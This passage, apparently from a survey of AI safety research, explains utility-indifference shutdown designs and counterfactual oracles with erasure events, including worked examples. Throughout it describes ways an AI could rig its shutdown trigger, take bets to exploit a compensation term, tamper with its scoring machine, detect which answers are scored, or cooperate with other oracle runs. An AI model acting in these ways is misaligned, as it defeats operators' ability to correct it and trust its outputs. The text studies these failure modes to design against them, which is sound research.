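5. Neither c nor z depends on the policy, so the second agent's value is the first agent's value times a positive number, plus a constant. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order.

The
 size of c makes no difference, so the designers could give the agent zero or a million when Z happens. However, the number in step 5 is positive only if z is below 1. Once the agent knows that Z has happened, D(π) is zero divided by zero, and the agent with the constant gets c whatever it does.

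In the example of the robot at the concert venue, let Z be "the human doesn't check the guest", which has a probability of 99 per cent, and let c be 0. The robot's rewards from the door and the bar are unchanged, but they count only for guests whom the human checks.

| Policy at the door | Average reward per guest if the human checked everyone | The robot's average reward per guest |
|---|---|---|
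| Go by looks | 1/6 | 1/600 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 0 | 0 |
| Ask everyone for ID | −1/2 | −1/200 |

Each reward in the last column is a hundredth of the one beside it, so the rewards are in the same order. The robot decides who gets a wristband by how people look, whereas under the original rewards it earned most by giving everyone one.

### If the agent can change the event

Steps 2 and 5 both assume that the agent can't rig Z. Suppose instead that it can. Z has a probability of one-half if the agent leaves it alone, and honest work earns 10 units when Z doesn't happen. The agent can prevent Z at a cost of 1 unit, or cause it for free. It can also buy the lottery ticket that pays 1,000 units one time in a million, and use a device that makes Z happen exactly when the ticket loses.

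| Plan | Score if the agent rules out Z | Score if c = 4 | Score if c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and leave Z alone | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Work and prevent Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cause Z | Undefined | 4 | 12 |
| Ticket and device | 1,000 | 4.001 | 12.001 |

The agents now behave differently. The agent that rules out Z has the lottery problem. The agent with a constant of 4 pays to prevent Z, and the agent with a constant of 12 makes Z happen, with the ticket adding only a tiny benefit.

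The last two columns show the off-button problem again. As in Thorstad's restatement of Thornley's first theorem, the agent cares only about the resulting outcomes, not about whether it manipulated the trigger. Effective disbelief doesn't make an agent indifferent to a trigger it can influence, so the design has to use a trigger that the agent already can't influence.

### Changing values instead of beliefs

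Designers could also try to produce the same behaviour by giving the agent false beliefs. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested setting the prior probability of the unwanted worlds to 0 and scaling up the rest. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect but thought it unwise for a self-improving AI. Such an AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior and conclude that the tampering made it less effective. It would still prefer one outcome to the other, so it might try to restore its original prior.

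An agent that gave heads a probability of 0 also can't update by the usual rule if the coin lands heads, because it would have to divide by zero. The agent with the constant reward gave heads a probability of one half, so it can update normally and conclude that its bet no longer affects its reward. Armstrong had this advantage in mind for question-answering systems, which would otherwise observe an event they took to be impossible.

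Accurate beliefs don't make the behaviour any more sensible, though. Another commenter imagined telling an AI that people would never destroy it. The AI might then give everyone a copy of its off switch because people would be slightly happier feeling in control, not realising that somebody would press one almost immediately. An agent with altered values might do the same even though it knew somebody would press one. Its bets and precautions therefore don't reliably show what it believes.

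### A shutdown signal with a rare fault

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, examined a design closer to Armstrong's original idea than the compensated button. An operator's press sends a signal down a wire, and a random fault very occasionally blocks it. The agent keeps its normal utility u if nobody presses or if the fault blocks the signal. If somebody presses and the signal arrives, the agent switches to the shutdown utility s plus a compensation term C. *Indifference utility functions*, a short note by Armstrong, writes this as a single function:

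(1 − J) × u + J × (s + C), where C = E[u | pressed, blocked] − E[s | pressed, received].

J is 1 if somebody presses and the signal arrives, and 0 otherwise. When J is 1, the two terms in s cancel on average, which leaves E[u | pressed, blocked]. A press is therefore worth the same to the agent whether or not the signal arrives, and the expected value of an action is

P(not pressed) × E[u | not pressed] + P(pressed) × E[u | pressed, blocked].

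This is the average of u under a distorted probability distribution. All the weight of "pressed and received" has moved onto "pressed and blocked". For an operator who presses on 9 days in 100 and a fault with a probability of one in a million, the figures are:

| Case | Real probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pressed and received | 0.08999991 | 0 |
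| Pressed and blocked | 0.00000009 | 0.09 |

The agent plans as if a case that really happens about once in 11 million days happened on 9 days in 100. But it still uses the correct total chance of a press, which makes this better than conditioning on an unpressed button. The overheating robot, for instance, now turns on its fan, because it no longer ignores the nine days on which it overheats and the operator presses the button.

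Fallenstein found no way to make the lottery trick work against this design when the fault is independent of everything else, but had no proof that it was impossible. The discussion under the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* provides much of such a proof. It returns to the dormant agent whose helper presses the button if it gets 5 units of wire or fewer, a plan that scored 8 under the compensated design. With the random fault, the plan scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5, its true value, because the days with little wire still count. A commenter showed that an agent in this position maximises u as if the change of goal always failed.

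A short calculation extends this to any event that the fault doesn't affect. Let L be "the ticket wins". The probability of L that the agent acts on is

P(L and not pressed) + P(pressed) × P(L | pressed, blocked).

If the fault is independent of both the ticket and the press, then P(L | pressed, blocked) equals P(L | pressed). The sum becomes P(L and not pressed) + P(L and pressed), which is P(L). So the agent uses the correct odds for the lottery, and no device that presses the button can change them.

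The argument fails without that independence. If the agent can influence the fault, it can make sure somebody presses the button and then build a device that blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. The event "pressed and blocked" then implies a winning ticket, so the plan scores 1,000 again. Independence also fails for anything that happens because of the fault. For example, an operator whose press has no effect may cut the power, and the agent plans as if this followed every press.

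### A bet it almost surely loses

Even when the fault is independent, the agent is still badly wrong about the fault itself. In Fallenstein's example, the agent promises a businessperson that it will have its own shutdown button pressed, then proposes a bet. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the fault blocks the signal, the businessperson pays ten times as much. Fallenstein puts the chance of a fault at one in 10^100, so the businessperson gladly agrees, and the agent loses everything.

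With assets of 100 units and a fault probability of one in a million, the bet's expected value is 0.000001 × 1,000 − 0.999999 × 100, a loss of about 99.999 units. The agent still takes the bet because it gives weight only to the case where the press fails. In that case it ends up with 1,100 units instead of 100, and the compensation term credits it with the same 1,100 when the signal arrives. It would also accept much worse odds.

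The bet also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. The agent treats the fault as certain only after a press; until then, it uses the correct probability and would gain nothing by betting on the fault. The original design made the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through once somebody has pressed, which doesn't stop the agent from pressing the button itself. Fallenstein also tried a version of the formula that avoids conditioning on a press, in case some action makes a press impossible, but it failed on the same bet.

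The compensation term depends on the agent's own estimates, which creates another incentive. *Double indifference is better indifference* points out that an agent which expects a change of goal gains by adjusting how it estimates. For example, if it raises its estimate of the value of work after a blocked press from 100 units to 150, its compensation rises by 50. It can distort its estimates only a little, because it will have to plan with them later. The post adds a further compensation term to cancel the gain from changing the estimates. That term is zero whenever each new way of estimating agrees on average with the one it replaces, so an agent that only updates honestly doesn't need it. Theorem 13's constant contains no estimate, which makes it safer in this respect.

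### Neglect of the ordinary world

Under the signal design, the overheating robot neglects only the days with a working press, which are 9 in 100. But with Taylor's three-sided die, the robot's utility is zero on 999,998 days in a million, including nearly every day that people will experience.

Acting as if the rare event were certain does no harm as long as an action has the same consequences on ordinary days as on the rare ones. A robot that cares only about the rare days but can't see the die works well every day. Harm can arise when the consequences differ. For example, a sealed log might record what the die did, and a supplier might offer a contract to be settled when somebody opens the log at the end of the year. If the mechanism moved or held the button, the robot gets one extra sheet of steel. If the mechanism did nothing, the supplier scraps a week's output. The robot signs even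 though it knows the supplier will almost certainly scrap the output, because it has nothing at stake in the worlds where that happens.

In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor attributed both the bad bets and the motive to manipulate operators to the design's ignoring most of the probability. Taylor thought a design that didn't do this would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

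There is some reason for that doubt. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* sets out two conditions that one might want an indifferent agent to meet:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions leave the probability of the event the same, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. In other words, the agent won't pay to change the event's probability.

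No agent can always meet both conditions without circular preferences. The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which an agent can bet on by sending a letter to either country. The courier is an eloquent pacifist and will probably talk the king he visits into surrendering. He also charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
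|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The agent starts with the courier in Northland and a bet on Northland. By sane pure bets, it should switch to a bet on Southland, which raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8. By weak indifference, it should then send that bet to Southland instead, because this saves the fee whoever wins. But now Southland will probably lose, so the agent should switch its bet to Northland. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee again and returns the agent to where it started.

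An agent that conditions on the winner with weights of one-half avoids the circle by betting badly. It scores both cheap plans at 0.5 and both expensive ones at 0.4, so it saves the fee and backs the country that will probably lose. The agent with the compensated button, described in the same post, does worse. It would bet a million paperclips against one that nobody will press the button, however likely a press is.

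A commenter objected that the sane pure bets condition isn't always desirable. An AI tasked with raising human intelligence could run careful trials, or release a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI. If nobody would press the button in either case, the condition favours the virus. This is a good objection to requiring the condition everywhere, because two plans can have the same chance of a press even though one achieves it by manipulating people. It doesn't justify the bets above, which lose and involve no manipulation.

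### Correcting the weights

Armstrong's later proposal no longer uses the rare event. After each action, it compares the expected weight on each of the two goals with the weight before the action and adds back any difference.

If the change is small, the correction is simple addition. Suppose the weight on shutdown is 0.5, and the robot takes an action after which the signs it sees will move the weight to either 0.7 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4, so the correction adds 0.1 to each outcome, making the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

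For a larger change, such as the one the robot made by locking the door, Armstrong's more careful version keeps every weight between 0 and 1 and otherwise stays as close as possible to the simple correction. The forum post *Translation counterfactual* describes an AI that raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. The weight on the pressed goal is then 0 if the button stays up and 2/3 if it goes down, so the average weight is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

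The lottery is an extreme case of a large change. The two goals start with equal weights, and the agent arranges for the first goal to apply only if its one-in-a-million ticket wins.

| Ticket | Probability | Weight on the first goal | Weight on the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |
| Loses | 0.999999 | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

The exact weight on the first goal after a loss is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶) / (2 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)). Multiplying it by the probability of losing gives 0.499999. Winning adds 0.000001, so the average weight on the first goal is still one-half. If money is equally useful for both goals, the plan scores 0.001, its real value, whereas an agent that conditions with fixed weights scores it at 500.

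A little of the incentive remains. If money helps only with the first goal, a ticket alone is worth 0.0005, because that goal has a weight of one-half whether the ticket wins or loses. Arranging for that goal to apply when the ticket wins raises the value to 0.001. The agent is matching its goal to its luck, much as the chess player did by reversing the reward before the coin flip, rather than exaggerating its luck. The correction removes the gain from changing how probable each goal is, but an agent can still influence which goal applies in which circumstances.

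The agent's bets are accurate, so it would turn down Fallenstein's bet. The impossibility proof then implies that it must violate weak indifference in some case. It does so when its utility in the war is the same whoever wins. The weights are then irrelevant, and the agent pays the courier's fee to help the side it has backed. The correction makes the agent indifferent to which goal a press selects, but not to the press's other effects.

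The drawback is that the agent may not pursue the goal that people chose. In the example with the 3/4 chance, an AI whose button goes down still gives a third of its weight to carrying on. Armstrong answers that the agent has its own interest in having people agree with its goal, and that if it later manipulates them into agreeing with the weights it has ended up with, this on average only undoes its earlier manipulation.

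That answer works better for an agent that has interfered with its button than for one that has simply behaved badly. The design needs a baseline for the chance of a press, and Armstrong suggested calculating it from a fixed default policy. For the robot that floods the workshop, the default could be standing idle. If operators would press the button on 1 per cent of idle days, the weight on shutdown starts at 0.01. Flooding raises the chance of a press to 91 per cent, and the correction has to bring the average weight back to 0.01. When an operator then presses the button, the weight on shutdown is 0.01/0.91, or about 1 per cent, so the robot keeps flooding the workshop.

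## Erasure events in question-answering AI

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply effective disbelief by rewarding an oracle only for answers that are erased unread, so it answers as if nobody will read what it writes.

### The counterfactual oracle

The design starts from pessimistic assumptions about what an oracle can do. At least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward maximiser chooses that output. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the motive. But if the reward never depended on the answer, the oracle would have no reason to be accurate either. The counterfactual oracle keeps a reason for accuracy:

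1. People ask for a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives a number o.
2. A random event E, the erasure, happens with a small probability.
3. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o).

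The score must come from a proper scoring rule, which is a rule whose average is highest when o is the expected value of F. Any strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, supplies such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

Let m be the expected value of F. The average score is then g(o) + (m − o) × g′(o), which is the height at m of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. A graph that curves upwards lies above any such line except where they touch, so the average score is below g(m) unless o = m. For example, if g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². When nobody reads the oracle's answer, the answer cannot affect F², so the oracle does best by making the squared error as small as possible.

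The best answer is E(F | E), where the first E stands for an expected value and the second for the erasure. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The reward is 0 whenever E does not happen, so the average reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].
2. P(E) is the same for every answer, so the oracle maximises its average score over the worlds where E happens. With a proper scoring rule, it does this by giving the expected value of F in those worlds.
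3. Nobody reads the answer in those worlds, so F does not depend on it there. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o, and the best answer is o = E(F | E).

The output that leads to release no longer helps the oracle. If E happens, nobody reads it, and if E does not happen, the oracle's reward is 0 whatever people do next. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. No arrow runs from the first world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

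As with other triggers, this works only if the oracle cannot affect the erasure itself.

The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. *Contest* (Armstrong 2019), a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, shows how to get advice about a choice this way. A funder with a million possible projects commits that, if an erasure happens, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival.

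The design does not need a reward function. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong replaces it with a program that predicts the next observation from all previous ones. A special marker enters the record whenever an erasure happens, and the program always predicts the observation that would follow the marker.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the predictions, the profits range from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people see a prediction, investors and customers react, and the company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction earns 4.2 + 3.6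 = 7.8 if people see a prediction of 6.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the others. A network that has learned the unread profits perfectly publishes u for a company that then earns 1.3u, so its published predictions are always 0.3u too low. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error is about 19, a typical error of 4.4 units. The experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about safety, because a network this small could not have manipulated investors anyway.

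An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read would look for a prediction p that comes true once published. Such a self-confirming prediction satisfies

p = 0.7u + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.7u and p = 1.75u.

For the company with an unread profit of 6, the self-confirming prediction is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor would find this number more useful than 6. The prediction does no harm here, because it is the only self-confirming one and it makes the company richer.

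Other cases have more than one self-confirming forecast. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year, but will certainly fail if a trusted oracle puts the chance above 50 per cent, because depositors will then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 100 per cent would both be accurate if published. The average squared error is 0.0475 for the first and 0 for the second, so an oracle scored on published forecasts predicts the collapse and thereby causes it. A counterfactual oracle answers 5 per cent.

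Erasure also helps when people want a warning to prove false. Suppose a road has a 90 per cent chance of a traffic jam, but drivers avoid it whenever the forecast is above 50 per cent, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. No published forecast can then be right. The counterfactual oracle answers 90 per cent, the drivers stay away, and the jam probably doesn't happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want self-negating prophecies of this kind when they ask about future risks.

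Armstrong suggests comparing an oracle's prediction given an erasure with its ordinary prediction, to see how far publication could change the outcome. The gap is 4.5 units for the company and up to 95 percentage points for the bank. But the comparison requires computing the self-confirming prediction, which the design was meant to avoid. It would be safer for a program to make the comparison and show people only whether the gap is large.

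### When people ask again

The derivation assumed that an erasure leaves people without an answer. If they then ask another oracle the same question, the first oracle should predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. They note that the first oracle gives E(F | E1), while people want E(F | E1, E2), where E1 and E2 are the two erasures.

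The company with an unread profit of 6 shows how much this matters. The table ignores the small chance that the later answers disappear too.

| Further attempts after an erasure | First oracle's answer | Profit if people read that answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.8 |
| One | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| Two | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| No limit | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Each further attempt brings the answer closer to the self-confirming prediction. This makes the answer more accurate, which gives people a reason to break the rule. A fixed limit on attempts still offers some protection. In the bank example, the last oracle in the series answers 5 per cent, which causes no panic, so the one before it also answers 5 per cent, and so on back to the first. With no limit there is no last oracle, and 100 per cent becomes a consistent answer again.

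In the forum post *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong worries that if erasures are very rare, people would ignore one when it happened and immediately ask again. If the probability were 1 in 100, they would expect erasures to happen sometimes and could prepare by making commitments or buying insurance. At that rate, someone who asked a question every working day would lose two or three answers a year. In Armstrong's sample question for the contest, the programmers wait a month after an erasure before asking any oracle again.

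Even a strict ban on repeating a question may not keep its answer hidden. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people may rephrase the question or break it into parts, and that answers to other questions can reveal the hidden answer. For example, an investor who has lost the profit forecast for one company could ask for its industry's total profit and subtract the forecasts for the other companies.

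An erasure may also affect people who don't ask again. Investors who rely on a yearly forecast may put off decisions when it doesn't arrive. E(F | E) is the expected profit in a world where people asked an oracle and got no answer, which may differ from the expected profit in a world where nobody asked.

### Several oracles at once

Two laboratories can cause the same problem even if both follow the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction assumes that nobody will read it but accounts for people reading the other oracle's prediction.

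In the company example, suppose that when one forecast is erased, the market reacts to the other as it did in the experiment. If the two forecasts are a and b, then a = 0.7u + 0.6b and b = 0.7u + 0.6a. The only solution is a = b = 1.75u, so two counterfactual oracles together give the self-confirming prediction that each was built to avoid. The chance that both answers are erased hardly changes this. If each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of erasure, both oracles answer about 10.4 instead of 10.5 for the company whose unread profit is 6.

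The bank is in more danger with two oracles, because erasure no longer rules out the disastrous forecast. If both forecast 5 per cent, neither can do better by changing its answer. The same is true if both forecast 100 per cent, because even if one forecast is erased, people will read the other and withdraw their money.

The remedy is for all oracles that might get the question to share a single random draw, so that their answers disappear together. Each oracle then predicts a world without any of the answers, and the forecast for the company returns to 6. This would require competing laboratories to share a random source and tell each other what they are asking, or to hide all answers at once, whatever the topic.

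A shared draw is also awkward when oracles are supposed to help with each other's questions. In the discussion of Armstrong's contest, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed scoring an erased answer by comparing it with the answer of a person who can consult the oracle about smaller questions. Wei Dai, another participant, asked whether the oracle might choose its smaller answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger suggested giving a reward only if all the smaller answers are erased too. With ten smaller questions and an independent 1 in 100 chance of erasure for each answer, all eleven answers would be erased once in 10²² attempts. A shared draw would erase them all once in 100 attempts, but Dai pointed out that the person would then have to do all the work without help, which defeats the purpose of letting them consult the oracle.

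Hubinger also worried that separate runs of the oracle might cooperate without communicating. Suppose each run reasons that the others think as it does, and that they would all score better if people became easier to predict. Each might then give answers that make people more predictable, relying on people to read the others' answers even when its own is erased. This requires oracles that treat their own choice as evidence about what similar systems will choose, rather than considering only what their own answer causes.

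### When a hostile AI writes what the oracle predicts

Dai entered the contest with a way to speed up research on AI safety. The idea is to ask a counterfactual oracle for the best posts that a research forum will publish over some future period, given that nobody sees the oracle's answer. The prediction should then resemble what people would have written by themselves. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those posts in order to manipulate people. A commenter called cousin_it extended the worry to every oracle that gives long answers. The danger arises like this:

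1. People ask the oracle to predict a text that will appear in a month, and an erasure hides the answer.
2. Within that month, a hostile AI gains control of the text.
3. The hostile AI writes instructions that would lead readers to build a copy of it.
4. An accurate oracle foresees this and gives the instructions as its answer.
5. Erasures are rare, so people almost always read that answer, and they build the hostile AI early.

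Erasure removes an oracle's own reason to influence its readers, but it does not change the motives of whoever produces the thing being predicted. That person could still use the prediction to pass readers a message. A six-digit profit figure has room for about 20 bits of message, while a forum post has room for thousands.

Dai replied that the hostile AI must be willing to give something up in its own world, where nobody reads the answer, for a benefit in a world where people do. This resembles a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A coin lands tails, and a stranger asks someone for $100. If it had landed heads, the stranger would have paid that person $10,000, but only if the stranger expected them to hand over the $100 on tails. An AI that cares only about what it can still cause would refuse to pay, and would have no reason to write the message. This limits the argument,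 though perhaps only weakly. If the erasure probability is 1 in 1,000, the worlds where people read the answer are together 999 times as likely as the others, and an AI in control of the world would need almost none of its resources to write a page of text.

The message can also travel back through a series of oracles. Suppose each predicts a week ahead. If Monday's answer is erased and people consult another oracle on Saturday, the text the Monday oracle must predict may already reflect a message from the following week. The commenter suggested using only short-range oracles and never running one within the range of another, but thought that people would be tempted to make exceptions and that the rule would need worldwide coordination.

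A less disruptive rule would suspend every oracle for a week after any erasure. This would break the chain, because each answer would depend only on the week after its own erasure, and people would rarely have to stop using oracles. But it would not stop a hostile AI that appeared within the week. The commenter concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all. Dai thought this was too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances.

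### Other worlds to suppose

Designers could also tell an oracle to suppose something more drastic than a hidden answer. Rubi and Johannes compare several possibilities.

| The oracle supposes that | Safety | Usefulness | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads this answer | Fails if people ask again or read another oracle's answer | High, because the supposed world is close to the real one | Possible with random erasures |
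| This oracle does not exist | Fails if people would build a replacement | Fairly high | No clear method |
| No oracle can exist | Best, because no other oracle can take its place | Limited, because the supposed world is very different | No known method |

The option in the middle row leads to a regress. An oracle that receives an important question has evidence that people want an oracle to answer it. If this oracle did not exist, they would probably build another, which would also assume its own absence. Each oracle's answer then depends on the next one's, and the answers can again settle on a self-confirming prediction.

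Supposing that no oracle can exist stops the regress, but it also changes the answers the oracle can give. Rubi and Johannes note that researchers in a world without AI might still produce useful work on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to define what counts as an oracle, because ordinary trading programs and people in an asset bubble also make predictions that sometimes fulfil themselves. There is no way to collect training examples, because no random event can put a question into a world where oracles are impossible.

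A compromise is for the oracle to predict what would happen if a much simpler oracle's answer were published instead of its own. If the simple oracle always predicts a profit of 5, the real one should answer 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2 for the company that would earn 6 if no forecast were read. The company then earns 8.52, so the published forecast is 1.32 too low, compared with 1.8 under ordinary erasure. Designers could train this oracle by occasionally publishing the simple oracle's answer in place of its own. People would always get a number, so they would have less reason to ask again, but some would make decisions based on a poor forecast. The real oracle's answer also depends heavily on which simple oracle is chosen. If the simple oracle put the bank's chance of failure at 60 per cent, it would start a panic, so the real oracle would forecast 100 per cent.

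*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasure into the machine's planning model. The oracle computes the best answer in a model world where nobody reads it, but in the real world people read every answer, so no erasure can tempt them to ask again. The drawback is that they have no erased cases to check the model against, so they could miss an error in how it represents what happens when an answer goes unread.

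### Erasure as random selection of training data

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explains that for a system that learns from examples, an erasure means that designers use the episode for training. The designers keep the oracle's answer in a protected store until they get the correct answer, or label, from a source the oracle cannot influence. A simple program measures the distance between the two answers, and the oracle learns from the result. The designers repeat this on a random sample of questions throughout the oracle's working life.

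The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described the same arrangement as counterfactual oversight. In ordinary machine learning, designers train a system on one set of data and then use it on another. The training data may go out of date or contain coincidences that do not hold elsewhere. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that under counterfactual oversight, any case may become a training case, and the choice is made at random after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell the training cases from the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases implies good behaviour on the others.

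The guarantee concerns average behaviour and provides less assurance about rare failures. Suppose an oracle gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 erased answers has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no dangerous answers, while a million published answers would contain about 100.

Christiano also applies the idea to supervision. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a machine consults a person on 0.001 per cent of its decisions, chosen at random. For every decision, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times a day, and that person could spend hours on each case. Christiano keeps the share above zero because the machine needs examples to learn from and the person needs practice.

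Dai at first thought that a secure program for computing the distance would prevent an oracle from cheating. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't favour tampering. It adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error on the current examples.

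This moves the problem to what the network has learned to aim at. One network might minimise the distance between its answer and the label, while another might minimise the number the program reports. They behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper. Dai then noticed that even the first, better-behaved network might try to change the label. The design therefore needs an oracle that acts as if it could not influence the label, even when it can. Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

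A network might also give up accuracy on one question to make later ones easier. Dai argued that gradient descent should remove this behavior, since it makes the current answer worse. Hubinger was less sure, because a network trained to plan ahead within an episode might also plan past the episode's end. The risk is greater with evolutionary methods because they keep the networks that survive over many episodes, and a network that makes its future questions easier is more likely to survive.

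### If the model can tell which answers count

Safety tests often use invented situations, and a model may notice that they differ from real use. A random draw made after the answer leaves no such clue in the question, so even a model that is very good at recognising tests can't recognise this one unless it can predict the draw. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure source of random numbers to choose the cases. His doubt is reasonable for a weak system, but a capable one might find the seed of an ordinary generator and predict the draw.

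The way people use the oracle can also reveal which questions will be selected for erasure. Operators may exempt urgent questions because they don't want to lose a flood warning, or exempt questions that the automatic system can't check. A model could learn from these exemptions which of its answers will never count toward its score.

The consequences depend on the kind of system. A perfect reward maximiser that correctly assigns zero probability to an erasure is like the concert-venue robot after the human has gone home. It has no reason to manipulate people or to give them a correct answer.

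A trained network is less predictable. Suppose it answers a million questions, 1,000 of which end in an erasure, and some feature of the question appears in 99.9 per cent of the erased cases and 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Erased | Read by people |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 999 | 999 |
| Feature absent | 1 | 998,001 |

Nearly all the questions that matter to people lack the feature, and the network has trained on only one such question. Its behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalises from 999 examples that look different. It might answer all of them honestly, but Christiano's guarantee no longer ensures this.

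Designers have both the answers people read and the ones nobody reads, so they can compare them. If chance alone decides which answers are read, the two sets should look alike, so a systematic difference in length, tone or the size of the forecasts would suggest that the network can tell which answers will be read. This comparison would miss a network that behaved differently on only a handful of questions.

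### Scientist AI and other successors

Scientist AI is the best-known current proposal for a safe question-answering system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an AI explicitly trained to have no goals in the world. They accept that this isn't enough by itself, because a system that only predicts could still end up choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies.

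*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out consequence-invariant training, a rule that keeps the effects of the predictor's published answers out of the data for the current training run and allows no training signal to favour a predictor because of those effects. Erasure achieves something similar by hiding the answers that are scored. Unlike a predictor trained with erasure, this one can still forecast the effects of its own answers, so it can describe the world in which people read them.

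A separate component, the scaffold, then handles predictions that change their own outcomes. If several would come true, it can choose a safer one, which for the bank would be 5 per cent. If none would come true, it can choose the one that comes closest. For the road, that is 50 per cent, which is 40 points too low because the drivers don't stay away. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 90 per cent is further from the truth once published, but it prevents the jam.

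This makes the choice between prophecies a step that people can inspect. But somebody has to define which outcome is safer. Rubi and Johannes had pointed out that choosing the prediction that is better for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which oracles were supposed to avoid. The safer outcome may be easy to define for a bank and much harder to define for an election forecast.

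*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to the supposition of an unread answer because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer. It proposes keeping that influence but having the oracle give a set of values when no single one stands out, so that the oracle doesn't choose among them. The answer may be less useful as a result. If the set for the bank included both 5 and 100 per cent, depositors would still have to decide what to do, and some might panic at the higher figure.

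Another approach is to ask about each possible response separately. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a Scientist AI that checks another AI's actions, such as installing a software patch, and a system that allows an action only if the predicted risks stay within set limits. A plain forecast of harm would be confusing, because a high forecast blocks the patch and so prevents the harm. The question should be how much harm the patch would do if the system allowed it.

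*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) agrees that conditioning on people's response removes the prediction's effect on the outcome, but points out that the predictor can still influence which response they choose. If it falsely gives the patch a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, the system blocks the patch, and nobody finds out that the true figure was 1 per cent. The paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses. Steering people towards an action with a more predictable result then brings no advantage, because it also makes the rival's forecast more accurate. People can read every answer, so the method avoids the problem of repeated questions, but it requires predictors that really compete. Hubinger feared that separate runs of an oracle might cooperate, and two cooperating predictors could still agree on a false forecast.

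## Activation events in designs that limit an AI's side effects

An activation event decides whether an AI runs at all, whereas an erasure hides one answer. Designers can therefore use an activation event to define what the world would have been like without the AI. In low-impact designs, the AI's goal penalises it for making the world differ from one in which it never started, so designers don't have to list everything it mustn't damage.

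### The world with the AI and the world without it

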